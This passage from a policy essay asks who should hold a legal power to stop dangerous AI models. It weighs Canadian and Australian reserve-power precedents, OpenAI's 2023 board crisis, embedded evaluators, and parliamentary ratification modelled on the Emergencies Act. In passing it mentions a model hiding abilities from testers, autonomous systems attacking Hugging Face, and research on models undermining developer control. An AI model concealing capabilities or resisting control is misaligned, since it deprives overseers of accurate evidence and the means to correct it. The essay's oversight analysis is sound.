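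### Seat counts and model logs

Newspapers widely reported Judith Guichon's reasons for refusing an election in British Columbia in 2017, so people could see the evidence without anyone's permission and decide whether they agreed with her conclusion.

Almost all the evidence for an AI stop order would come from the developer's test results and records of what the model did. Lieu's draft would exempt from freedom-of-information laws any nonpublic material that companies gave the Secretary under it. The Secretary would have to explain the decision to Congress, but would have no deadline and no duty to publish the explanation. Some secrecy is necessary, but a summary of what kind of incident occurred, when it occurred, and who confirmed it would rarely help an attacker.

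Ten deaths are easy to count, but the Secretary must also decide that the model caused them and that nobody intended what it did. If patients died after a hospital used a model to manage its drug orders, investigators might need months to separate the model's mistakes from the staff's. Concealment is even harder to prove. If a model fails to display an ability during monitoring, it may have hidden the ability or the testers may have asked the wrong questions, and specialists with full access could disagree about which happened.

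Another advantage of the reserve powers is that using one tends to produce better evidence of whether the decision was right. When Byng refused King an election, the House remained in place, and its votes showed within days whether Meighen could govern. After a stop order, no disaster occurs whether the model was dangerous or harmless, so the outcome gives neither critics nor supporters of the order a reason to change their minds.

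For this reason, the requirement in Lieu's draft that a company receiving an order preserve the model and the records of its activity may be among the draft's most valuable parts. Independent testers could then examine the stopped model under controlled conditions and find out whether the stated danger was real. Their findings would come too late for the first few days, but they would give a court or legislature better evidence than two competing assertions. The draft provides for audits of whether the company obeyed the order, but not of whether the order was justified.

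Two of the proposals come closer to a trigger that outsiders can check. ARI would make each developer publish a safety framework that sets out the test results or behaviour at which it must respond, including the conditions for stopping development or use. For models on public release, the developer would also have to publish information about its test results. Anyone could then check whether a model had passed a limit its developer had set, and if it had, the developer would struggle to call a stop order arbitrary. Because developers would have a reason to set lenient limits, ARI wants the government to set minimum standards for the frameworks and examiners to test the models themselves.

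The British clause's enforcement powers include a simpler example. Regulations could let the minister turn systems off if a company had failed to install shutdown equipment or hold a required emergency exercise. Checking whether an exercise took place is nearly as easy as checking the date of an election. But the same power would extend to offences that the minister reasonably believed "may be about to be committed", so the minister would again have to guess.

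Triggers based on missed duties can cover only some cases, since a company might pass every inspection and still release a dangerous model. An AI override therefore also requires a judgment about whether the model is dangerous, even though later British guidance could omit Lascelles's test of economic harm. Somebody has to make that judgment from evidence that most of the public will not see, so the choice of that person matters more than the choice of a Governor General whose decision rests on a count of seats.

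## Who holds the power, what they know and who can remove them

The prime minister chooses the Governor General and can have her removed, although she may one day have to refuse that prime minister's advice. In Canada, custom and fear of scandal have kept this from mattering much. In Australia in 1975, the risk of being removed gave the Governor General a reason to dismiss the prime minister without warning. The holder of an AI override would need more secure tenure and access to a private company's internal information.

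### Chosen and removed on advice

For decades after Confederation, the Crown chose Governors General on the advice of British ministers. HillNotes (2026), a Library of Parliament publication, says the Imperial Conference of 1930 settled the present practice, under which the Crown follows the advice of the Canadian cabinet. In effect, the prime minister now chooses the Governor General.

Some prime ministers have asked for help choosing a Governor General. In 2010 Stephen Harper set up a committee to consider whether the next Governor General would "be able to serve without partisanship". He created a standing committee in 2012, but it fell dormant after the 2015 election. The government set up another group in 2021, co-chaired by a cabinet minister. When Mark Carney announced Louise Arbour's appointment in 2026, he did not say that any group had advised him.

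The Governor General serves at pleasure, which means the Crown can end the appointment at any time without giving a reason. By convention, a term lasts five years and the Crown removes a Governor General on the prime minister's advice, according to the preamble to *Bill C-569*, a 2013–14 House of Commons proposal that never became law. The bill would have made prime ministers follow a set procedure for appointment and removal, though they could still have ignored an advisory committee's recommendations.

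No prime minister has ever had a Canadian Governor General dismissed. A prime minister who tried it to avoid a refusal would look guilty, and the King might delay acting on the request. A Governor General's reputation also helps protect against dismissal. Arbour is a retired Supreme Court judge, as ABC News notes, so a prime minister would struggle to persuade anyone that she had misunderstood the constitution.

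Lieutenant Governors have more legal protection than the Governor General. According to the Government of Canada's *Organization Profile*, the federal government cannot remove a Lieutenant Governor within five years of appointment except for a cause that it gives in writing and reports to both Houses of Parliament. The premier has no say in the removal, so Christy Clark could not have had Judith Guichon dismissed for refusing her an election in 2017, which may have made refusing a little easier.

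Requiring a government to state a cause for removing an official can be a weak safeguard, because a government that may decide what counts as a cause can usually find one. In 1879 Sir John A. Macdonald's federal government removed Luc Letellier de Saint-Just, the Lieutenant Governor of Quebec, who had dismissed a Conservative premier the year before. It gave as its cause that his usefulness was gone.

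Byng was safer from removal in 1926 than Arbour is now, because the British government still controlled his office and Leo Amery, the Dominions Secretary, supported him. He could tell Mackenzie King on a Saturday that he meant to refuse him a dissolution and let him argue until Monday. A Governor General who did that today would give the prime minister two days to ask the King for their removal.

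### Australia in 1975

Gough Whitlam's Labor government had a majority in Australia's House of Representatives but not in the Senate, which is elected and can block a budget. In October 1975 opposition senators refused to pass the budget bills until Whitlam called a general election. He would not, and the government was weeks away from running out of money.

On 11 November Whitlam went to the Governor General, Sir John Kerr, to ask for a half-Senate election. Kerr dismissed him and made the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, caretaker prime minister. That afternoon the Senate passed the budget and the House voted against Fraser. Kerr then dissolved both chambers, and Fraser easily won the December election.

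The National Archives of Australia holds 212 letters from Kerr's time in office, most of them between him and Sir Martin Charteris, the Queen's private secretary. It released them in 2020, after the historian Jenny Hocking fought a four-year court case for them. They show that Kerr worried a great deal about losing his job. In September 1975 he asked Prince Charles what would happen if Whitlam tried to have him recalled. Charteris replied on 2 October, in a letter quoted by the Australian journal Pearls and Irritations, that the Queen "would take most unkindly" to such a request but in the end "would have no option but to follow the advice of her Prime Minister".

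Later that month, at an official dinner, Whitlam joked that it might come down to whether he got the Queen to recall Kerr before Kerr dismissed him. Kerr reported that everyone laughed, but he told Charteris that he heard an "underlying seriousness" in such remarks, according to The Canberra Times. He had some reason to, because Whitlam had recently advised the Queen to withdraw Sir Colin Hannah's standby commission to act as Governor General, and she had done so. Hannah, the governor of Queensland, had accused the government of "fumbling ineptitude". Anne Twomey, writing in The Conversation, thinks the withdrawal persuaded Kerr that Whitlam would not hesitate to seek his recall.

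Kerr could dismiss Whitlam immediately, but Whitlam could remove Kerr only through a reluctant palace. Kerr had this advantage only as long as Whitlam did not know what Kerr was planning. A Governor General is supposed to counsel and warn a prime minister, but this gave Kerr a personal reason not to.

Kerr's defenders argue that a government that cannot pass a budget must resign or face the voters, and that Kerr put the matter to them within five weeks. Eugene Forsey, Byng's great defender, also defended Kerr. According to another article in The Conversation, which is much more critical of the palace, Charteris added a handwritten postscript directing Kerr to Forsey's opinion that a dissolution was legitimate when a government could not get its money bills through.

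The critics answer that Whitlam still had the confidence of the House. The money had not yet run out, and a few opposition senators might have given way. They also object that Kerr misled Whitlam by hiding his intentions.

This last objection is the hardest to answer. Kerr's fear of being removed explains his secrecy but doesn't justify it, because he could have warned Whitlam at their meeting that he would be dismissed unless he agreed to a general election. If Whitlam had then gone to telephone London, where it was the middle of the night, Kerr could have dismissed him before anyone there had acted. Twomey points out that Kerr knew he didn't need to race Whitlam.

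Kerr also gave the palace no advance notice. He wrote on the day of the dismissal that this was because the responsibility was his, according to InDaily's *Kerr told Queen about potential for Whitlam dismissal* (2020). Byng had given much the same reason for not cabling London. But the letters show that the palace had known for months that Kerr was considering a dismissal. Twomey finds no encouragement in them, and Charteris had told Kerr to treat the reserve powers as a last resort. Hocking objects that the palace should not have been discussing the matter with Kerr without Whitlam's knowledge. She has a point, but the palace's clearest statement to Kerr about his own position was that it could not protect him.

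The dismissal also gave Kerr a stake in the election, because his own future might depend on a victory for Fraser, whom he had put in office. On 24 November he asked Charteris whether he should resign if Whitlam won, according to summaries by the National Archives of Australia (2020). Four days later he was thinking of announcing that he did not intend to resign, but worried that people would see this as political.

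Whitlam had chosen Kerr himself. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, calls this a bad choice, because Whitlam thought of the Governor General as a "cipher" and Kerr refused to be one. Whitlam's power to appoint Kerr therefore gave him little control, and his power to remove Kerr made Kerr more dangerous. A minister who could dismiss the holder of an AI override would create the same problem. A bold holder who expected dismissal might issue a stop order without warning, before the tests were finished, because there might be no later chance, while a timid one would never issue an order.

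### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Secure tenure would not have been enough for the directors of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company, and its directors were, on paper, among the most independent people in the industry. They owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and no investor could remove them.

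On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave almost no details. By Monday Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees were threatening to leave. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

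Helen Toner, one of those three, said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors had given no warning because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. She also said he had been trying to push her off the board over a research paper she had co-written. If she is right, the dispute resembled the one between Kerr and Whitlam in 1975, in that each side had reason to act before the other could remove them.

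The directors also had no one like Meighen, who was willing to take over and had a large party behind him. They made Mira Murati interim chief executive, but she supported Altman's return, and they replaced her within days. An outside law firm later concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Dismissing a chief executive is different from stopping a model, and a state can enforce its orders in ways a private board cannot. But the holder of an AI override would also need cooperation, because the company's engineers are the ones who know how to take its systems down safely. The engineers and the public would want to know the reason for the shutdown. The directors' failure to explain themselves probably hurt them as much as Microsoft's offer did.

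OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the company and the right to appoint the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can make the company hold back a model's release. Directors worried about a model therefore have a milder option than sacking the chief executive, and they are more likely to use it. The Foundation's directors are still not very separate from the company, because nearly all of them also sat on its board when OpenAI reorganised. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was an exception.

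### Four possible holders

Most current bills would let a minister or senior official issue a stop order. Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such a power and when. The main alternatives to a minister are a judge, a permanent commission with its own staff, and a panel of outside experts that meets only when called.

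| Holder | Appointment and term | Removal | Main conflict of interest | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | The prime minister's choice; no fixed term | At any time, on the prime minister's advice | Shares the cabinet's stake in the result | Hours |
| Judge | The cabinet's choice; serves until 75 | Only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it | The courts may have to review the order | Hours, once somebody applies |
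| Commission | Both Houses approve each member; one long term | For a cause the statute defines, if both Houses ask for it | Members' past and future jobs in the industry | Hours, if its staff already know the model |
| Panel | Several institutions name members; fixed terms | For a cause the statute defines, if a court agrees | Members' current employers, clients and shares | A day or more |

A minister can act quickly and has a department to call on, as Howard Lutnick had in June. But a prime minister who disliked a stop order could replace the minister the same day, so a minister could never use the power against the cabinet.

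Judges have the most secure tenure. Under section 99 of the Constitution Act, 1867, superior court judges serve during good behaviour, and Parliament has never removed one. They are also used to hearing urgent applications and secret evidence. But if only the government could apply for a stop order, a cabinet that preferred to leave a dangerous model running could prevent an order by not applying. Few judges know much about frontier models, and courts reviewing a stop order would be reviewing a fellow judge's decision.

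A commission could be nearly as secure. The Auditor General of Canada, who checks the government's accounts, is a good model. The cabinet appoints the Auditor General to a non-renewable ten-year term, after consulting the other parties and with the approval of both Houses. Someone who can't be reappointed has no need to please anyone to win another term. Commissioners may still hope to work for a developer later, so they would need a ban on such jobs for some years after leaving.

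The panel has the worst conflicts of interest, because most people who understand frontier models work for, advise or own shares in the companies that build them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a sensible minimum for outside evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company they examine and not depend on it financially. A panel that met this standard might be short of people with recent experience. But a minister would find it harder to intimidate several members from different institutions than one official.

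The commission, subject to judicial review, looks like the best choice for Canada. One member on duty could issue a short-term order and the others could confirm it the next day, which would avoid most of the delay of waiting for a group to meet.

### Why an American commission would be weaker

Congress could not give the members of such a commission the same protection. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection laws, although a statute let presidents remove commissioners only for cause. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in his favor on 29 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that Congress had relied on when creating independent agencies.

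Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove people who use the president's power. "Then, and only then, can they remain accountable to the President", he wrote, as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, a law firm commentary, reads the decision as covering the heads of all agencies that exercise executive power. Making a company withdraw a model would almost certainly count as exercising that power. Congress could still create an AI commission, but the president could dismiss its members for issuing or declining to issue a stop order.

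Roberts did accept that some offices have no executive power, and gave the federal courts and the central bank, the Federal Reserve, as examples, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On the same day, the Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, on the narrow ground that the administration had not let her argue her case before Trump fired her for cause (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). A body that takes AI models offline would be hard to present as a kind of central bank.

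That leaves the courts as the most secure American holder of the power. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation fits the ruling well because it requires officials to go to a judge within 72 hours. Congress could also give the evidence to a body like its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, which can investigate and publish findings but cannot give orders to companies. A president could ignore those findings, but would have to do so publicly.

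### What the holder can know

Nearly all the evidence for a stop order belongs to the developer, so the holder of the override would need a way to access it.

Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with some of the access its own staff have, are one possible source. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them after details came out of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

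Anthropic went first, saying on 15 October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

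METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still tell readers about these redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

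An earlier exercise went more smoothly. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. The two reports deal with different subjects, but deeper access could plausibly produce more evidence that a company wants to keep secret.

Readers of the November report have to trust METR, but a holder of the override power with a legal right to the full version would not. The full version still might not settle much, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

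OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

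Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepted unusually clear terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have six weeks for the pilot, that OpenAI must approve each of them, and that OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to redact other private information. But the complete findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a release.

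A statute could make the holder of the override a second recipient of such reports. That would largely solve the problem of limits on publication, since the holder needs the evidence more than the public does. OpenAI would still control what the evaluators see. These programmes are also voluntary, so a developer could narrow one just as its models became more worrying. An evaluator in that position depends on the developer it is checking, like a Governor General whom the prime minister can dismiss at will.

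Restricted contact with employees is a particular weakness. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it and is not on a pre-approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing", and complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for this work exist yet. That is true, but an engineer who knew that managers had quietly cancelled a safety test would be unlikely to report it through them.

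In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's embedded-evaluator programme and thinks the partners are credible, but says it falls well short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He considers Goodfire's part closer to contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A lab's evaluator would not be a safe source for a stop order if the lab might one day buy it.

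None of these teams has the power to stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. The findings would carry more weight if the holder of the override could act on them, but developers would probably also become more careful about what they let evaluators see. The law would therefore have to require developers to give evaluators access.

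Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines how this might work at an invented company. A team of ten to twelve federal examiners works there permanently, as bank supervisors do at the largest American banks, and the company cannot refuse them. Their daily presence lets them notice when a test that used to take six weeks takes two. A separate group of government specialists then tests each new model for up to 30 days without its safeguards. The story is fiction, so it is no evidence that the scheme would succeed, but it does address the problem of speed, because a holder of the override who received a warning on a Friday night could telephone someone who already knew the model.

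Examiners who have spent two years in the developer's building may also come to see its problems as the company does. They should advise the holder of the power, but someone who does not work alongside the developer's staff should decide whether to issue the order.

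## Who answers for the decision afterwards

Canadians cannot vote out a Governor General who refuses a prime minister's advice. By convention, the government that takes office because of the refusal must take responsibility for it, so that voters can hold somebody accountable at an election. If the holder of an AI override issued a stop order, no new government would take office to defend it, so a statute would have to make somebody else responsible. Canada's Emergencies Act, which the cabinet has used once, already contains many of the rules such a statute would need.

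### The next government takes responsibility

Ministers answer to the House for what the Crown does. When the Governor General follows their advice, they are answering for their own decision. If she refuses it, they can accept the refusal and stay in office, or resign. If they resign, she needs new ministers, who take responsibility for the refusal by accepting office. The House can then punish the refusal by voting them out.

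In a well-known British example, William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government in November 1834 while Melbourne's eventual successor, Sir Robert Peel, was in Italy. Peel had no part in the decision, but he told the House of Commons that he had become responsible for it by taking office. The House defeated him repeatedly, and Melbourne was prime minister again by the end of April 1835.

The doctrine also limits when a Governor General can refuse ministers' advice. If the ministers resigned and no other leader was willing to govern, the country would have no government and no one would defend the refusal. Byng took that risk in 1926, and King's resignation left Byng with no ministers, which Forsey, in a passage Russell quotes, thought was "without precedent in the history of the Empire". No politician answered for Byng's refusal until Meighen accepted office that night.

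Byng was wrong to tell Amery that the consequences would be his alone. Byng's refusal stood only as long as Meighen could keep the confidence of the House, which was four days. Meighen then lost the election, while Byng went home that autumn at the end of his term. This was hard on Meighen, but he had accepted the risk in return for becoming prime minister.

The doctrine works better if the Governor General can find out beforehand whether another government is possible. Russell suggests borrowing the *informateur* from Scandinavia, someone the Crown appoints to ask party leaders what they intend, so that the Governor General doesn't have to negotiate with them. Russell thinks governors of Australian states, who have refused more elections than anyone else, have been too ready to get involved personally. An *informateur* might have obtained the Progressives' promises before Byng refused King.

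### Judges and the 2025 prorogation

When a Governor General accepts advice, the prime minister who gave it answers to the House. But if the advice was to prorogue Parliament, the House isn't sitting and cannot question anyone.

Justin Trudeau announced a prorogation of Parliament on 6 January 2025, while the opposition parties were promising to vote him out. It was to last 77 days, longer than any of the three contested prorogations before it. Two days later, David MacKinnon and Aris Lavranos of Nova Scotia asked the Federal Court to set aside his advice to prorogue.

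The government replied that the courts had no role. It argued that a prime minister advises the Governor General under a convention, which courts do not enforce. It also argued that judges should stay out because the legal decision belonged to the Governor General, who could have used the reserve power to refuse.

In *MacKinnon v. Canada* (2025), the Federal Court held that the possibility of a Governor General refusing a prorogation did not protect the prime minister's advice from judicial review. Chief Justice Paul Crampton noted that no Governor General was known to have refused one, and he called the advice "a critical lynchpin" of the power to prorogue. A prime minister who exceeded the legal limits of that power would unlawfully prevent elected members from doing their work.

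Crampton would decide only whether Trudeau had exceeded constitutional or other legal limits, not whether the prorogation was wise. MacKinnon and Lavranos lost. They could not show when a confidence vote would have taken place if Parliament had kept sitting, and they conceded that the government still had the House's confidence. A Conservative motion of no confidence had failed in December by 180 votes to 152. Trudeau had also given several reasons for the prorogation. Some concerned the Liberals' search for a new leader, but he also said that Parliament had been paralysed for months, and Crampton found it impossible to separate the party reasons from the rest.

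The applicants relied on a British case from 2019, apparently the only one in which a Commonwealth court has overturned a prorogation. Boris Johnson had closed Parliament a few weeks before Britain was due to leave the European Union. Crampton did not think the Canadian circumstances were similarly exceptional.

The law blog Double Aspect's *(Pro)Rogue-ish* (2025) welcomes the result but has reservations about the reasoning. In National Magazine's *Federal court dismisses prorogation challenge but opens the door to future attempts*, the scholar Macfarlane says courts "are not well equipped to deal with the unwritten constitution". His concern is reasonable, since a judge could easily turn a vague constitutional principle into a rule about when the House must sit. But Crampton applied those principles cautiously, and if courts could never review advice to prorogue, a prime minister could close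 the House for most of a year with only the Governor General to stop him.

Time was a bigger practical problem. Crampton expedited the case over the government's objection, but his judgment still took eight weeks, which left only 18 days of the prorogation. Mark Carney then became prime minister and had Parliament dissolved before the applicants filed their appeal.

On 22 April 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal agreed that the appeal was moot, meaning that a ruling could no longer affect the original dispute (Mactavish, 2026). The court decided to hear it anyway, because prorogations last about 40 days on average and nearly always end before an appeal can be heard. It left open whether judges may review a prime minister's advice to prorogue, and does not appear to have ruled on that since.

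MacKinnon and Lavranos challenged advice that the Governor General had accepted, so their case did not test whether a court could review a refusal to follow advice. The House and the voters still decide whether a refusal like Byng's stands.

### The rules of the Emergencies Act

Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, under which a cabinet proclamation was "conclusive evidence" of war or insurrection that courts could not question. Critics objected in particular to how the government used that power in October 1970, after Quebec separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister.

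To declare an emergency under Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988), the cabinet must believe "on reasonable grounds" that there is a national emergency. A national emergency is an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. It must either seriously endanger people's lives, health or safety on a scale that a province cannot handle, or seriously threaten the government's ability to protect the country's sovereignty, security and territory.

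The four kinds of emergency carry different powers and time limits. Unless the cabinet renews it, a declaration expires after 30 days for a public order emergency, 60 for an international emergency, 90 for a natural disaster, epidemic or accident, and 120 for a war. A public order emergency must also arise from "threats to the security of Canada". Parliament took that phrase's definition from the statute governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates such threats. The definition covers espionage, sabotage, clandestine foreign interference, attempts to overthrow the government, and serious political violence.

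The cabinet must consult the affected provinces before declaring a public order emergency. If the emergency affects several provinces and waiting would endanger the response, the cabinet can consult some of them afterwards. If it affects only one province, the cabinet can declare it only after that province's government says it cannot handle the emergency.

The declaration takes effect at once, and the cabinet then has to defend it in Parliament.

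| Check | Rule for a public order emergency | What happened in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A minister puts a motion and the cabinet's reasons before both Houses within seven sitting days | Ministers did this after two days |
| Confirmation | Each House debates the motion; if either rejects it, the emergency ends that day | The Commons confirmed it after seven days; the Senate had not voted when it ended |
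| Expiry | 30 days, unless the cabinet renews it | The cabinet ended it after nine days |
| Inquiry | The cabinet must start one within 60 days of the end, and Parliament must receive the report within 360 | A judge reported in February 2023 |

Twenty members of the Commons or ten senators can file a motion to end an emergency without waiting for the cabinet's motion. Their House must take it up within three sitting days, debate it for no more than ten hours and then vote. A committee with members from both Houses, all sworn to secrecy, also reviews how the government uses emergency powers.

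People who lose money or property because of the emergency measures can claim reasonable compensation, even if the measures were lawful. They have to give up their right to sue in return. Anyone unhappy with the amount can appeal to a judge of the Federal Court.

The confirmation procedure has two weaknesses. The Act sets a deadline for putting the cabinet's motion before Parliament but none for voting on it, since debate continues until the House is "ready for the question". The deadline also counts only days on which the House sits. If a cabinet declares an emergency during a prorogation, Parliament must meet within seven days. On a literal reading, that duty does not apply if the cabinet declares the emergency first and prorogues Parliament the next day. The deadline would then stop running, and the emergency could last up to 30 days without a vote.

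### The convoy of 2022

The cabinet first used the Act against the "Freedom Convoy", a protest against COVID-19 restrictions. Hundreds of trucks and other vehicles began blocking the centre of Ottawa on 28 January 2022, and other protesters closed several crossings on the American border. On 14 February the cabinet declared a public order emergency. It banned some public gatherings, gave itself power to compel towing companies to remove trucks, and told banks to freeze participants' accounts. Banks froze about 257. Police cleared the Ottawa streets within a week, and the cabinet ended the emergency on 23 February.

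Police had already reopened some of the crossings under ordinary law. They removed the protesters from the Ambassador Bridge in Windsor, the busiest of the crossings, on 13 February, two days after a court ordered an end to the blockade.

Justice Paul Rouleau led the compulsory inquiry. He heard from Trudeau and eight other ministers, and concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's threshold. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the government had not. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his decision in January 2026, and agreed that some of the measures had violated the constitutional rights to free expression and protection from unreasonable searches.

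*Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal* (Bronskill, 2026) reports that the court agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups. Nearly five years after the emergency ended, the courts have not finally settled whether it was lawful.

### Why Rouleau and the courts disagreed

The Federal Court of Appeal noted that both sides largely accepted the same account of the protests. They disagreed about what the threshold meant and how much freedom the cabinet had to decide whether it had been met.

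Rouleau had to investigate how the emergency came about and how the government handled it. He observed that reasonable people can disagree about words such as "threat" and "serious", so he could find the cabinet's view reasonable without ruling out the opposite one. He also accepted that his conclusions would not bind a court.

The judges found that the cabinet has wide discretion over whether to declare an emergency, but only if the facts meet the legal definition. The Federal Court of Appeal held that "serious violence" against people must involve at least bodily harm, and that economic losses alone do not count as violence against property. Otherwise, it reasoned, a government could treat almost any blockade of a railway or pipeline as a national security threat.

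On that definition, the cabinet's evidence was thin. The only clear threat of serious violence was at Coutts, Alberta, where police had seized 14 guns and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder. CSIS had concluded that the protests did not meet the legal definition of a security threat. In a memorandum, the head of the civil service advised Trudeau that the situation did meet it, but warned that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge". Officials never supplied the more detailed threat assessment promised in the memorandum.

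The government argues that the judges relied on hindsight. According to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026), the government told the Supreme Court that the judges' approach would hamper governments in future crises. Mosley lent this argument some support when he wrote that he had first leaned towards finding the decision reasonable, and that he might have agreed to invoke the Act if he had been one of the people deciding.

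The complaint is only partly fair. The CSIS assessment and the warning in the memorandum existed before the declaration. But the judges also saw an email in which the head of the national police said that officers had not yet used every tool available. She had not been able to present that view to the ministers' crisis meeting on 13 February, so most of the ministers probably did not know about it.

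The courts have the better reading of the Act. The original bill would have let the cabinet declare an emergency if it was "of the opinion" that one existed. Parliament replaced that wording with "reasonable grounds", and the minister in charge, Perrin Beatty, said this would let people challenge a declaration in court. If the definition is too narrow for a modern emergency, Parliament can change it. The ruling is still unusual, since judges have traditionally deferred to governments over emergencies, as Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) points out.

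Rouleau sided with the government, but his inquiry helped the people suing it. The courts got the memorandum, the email and a summary of the CSIS evidence from the inquiry. Without it, the judges would have had to rely much more on the cabinet's published reasons.

### Ratifying a stop order

When the holder of an AI override issues a stop order, no new ministry takes office to answer for it, and the existing one may oppose it. If a named body ratified the order within a deadline, its members would be responsible for it, much as Meighen, by taking office, became responsible for Byng's refusal to dissolve Parliament.

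In Canada that body should be the House of Commons, because giving the role to a minister would give the cabinet a veto. Judges could rule on whether an order was lawful, as some of the American and British proposals provide, but they are less suited to deciding whether stopping a dangerous model is worth the disruption to hospitals and businesses that use it. The two questions can have different answers, as in Mosley's ruling, which found the decision unlawful even though he had considerable sympathy with it. The Senate could also vote, as it can under the Emergencies Act, but its members are appointed, so voters could not hold them responsible.

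The Act's procedure would need some changes. Its confirmation motion requires a minister's signature, which a cabinet opposed to a stop order could withhold, so the Speaker should have to put the order before the House. The deadline should apply to the vote itself and run in calendar days. About a week would give members time to hear evidence without leaving the model offline for long on one unelected body's authority. The ten-hour limit on debate would stop either side from talking until the order lapsed.

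The House would also have to meet even if the prime minister had prorogued Parliament. Otherwise, a prime minister who disliked an order could prorogue Parliament and wait for the order to lapse. If an order instead stayed in force until the House voted, a prime minister who liked it could prolong it the same way. During an election there are no members to recall, so the statute would need a substitute, perhaps a judge who could extend the order until the new House met.

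If the House refuses to ratify an order, the order should end that day. The holder should not be able to issue it again without new evidence, because repeated orders would make the vote meaningless. But the holder should stay in office, because a commission that could be removed over a failed vote would consider its support in the House before it examined the model.

The Emergencies Act's compensation rule is harder to copy, because the public would have to pay a developer for lost sales even if the developer's own carelessness had made the stop order necessary. It would be fairer to pay the developer only if a court later found the order unlawful or an inquiry found it unjustified. Customers who had done nothing wrong would have a stronger claim to compensation.

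The main objection to ratification is that it would make stop orders political. Members would probably vote with their parties, and few could assess the evidence themselves. Ministers could declare the vote a matter of confidence, as Trudeau hinted he might before the Commons vote in 2022. Members would then have to weigh the risk of an election as well as the danger of the model. A large developer could lobby them during the week before the vote. The holder might anticipate all this and act only against companies with little support in Parliament.

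Members would also have less reason than Meighen to accept responsibility. He became prime minister by defending Byng's decision, but a member who votes to keep a popular model offline can expect mostly complaints from constituents.

These are serious drawbacks, but without ratification, nobody whom voters can remove would be accountable for the order. If a commission with secure tenure kept a harmless model offline for months, voters could do nothing about it. With ratification, legislators could end a stop order after a week, but they could not prevent the holder from stopping a dangerous model on the first night.

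A secret ballot would reduce the pressure from party leaders, but voters would not know which members had supported the order. Copying the committee whose members take an oath of secrecy would be better. A small group from all the main parties could examine the developer's test results and the holder's reasons, then tell the House whether the evidence supported the order. Other members would still vote in public, and ignoring a recommendation from colleagues who had seen the evidence would be politically risky.

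An independent inquiry should follow every stop order, including those the House rejects. If members have put a dangerous model back into use, they need to know quickly, and the holder needs the new evidence to issue another order. The Emergencies Act allows almost a year for an inquiry's report to reach Parliament, which is far too long when the model may already be running again.

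## What a stop order can reach

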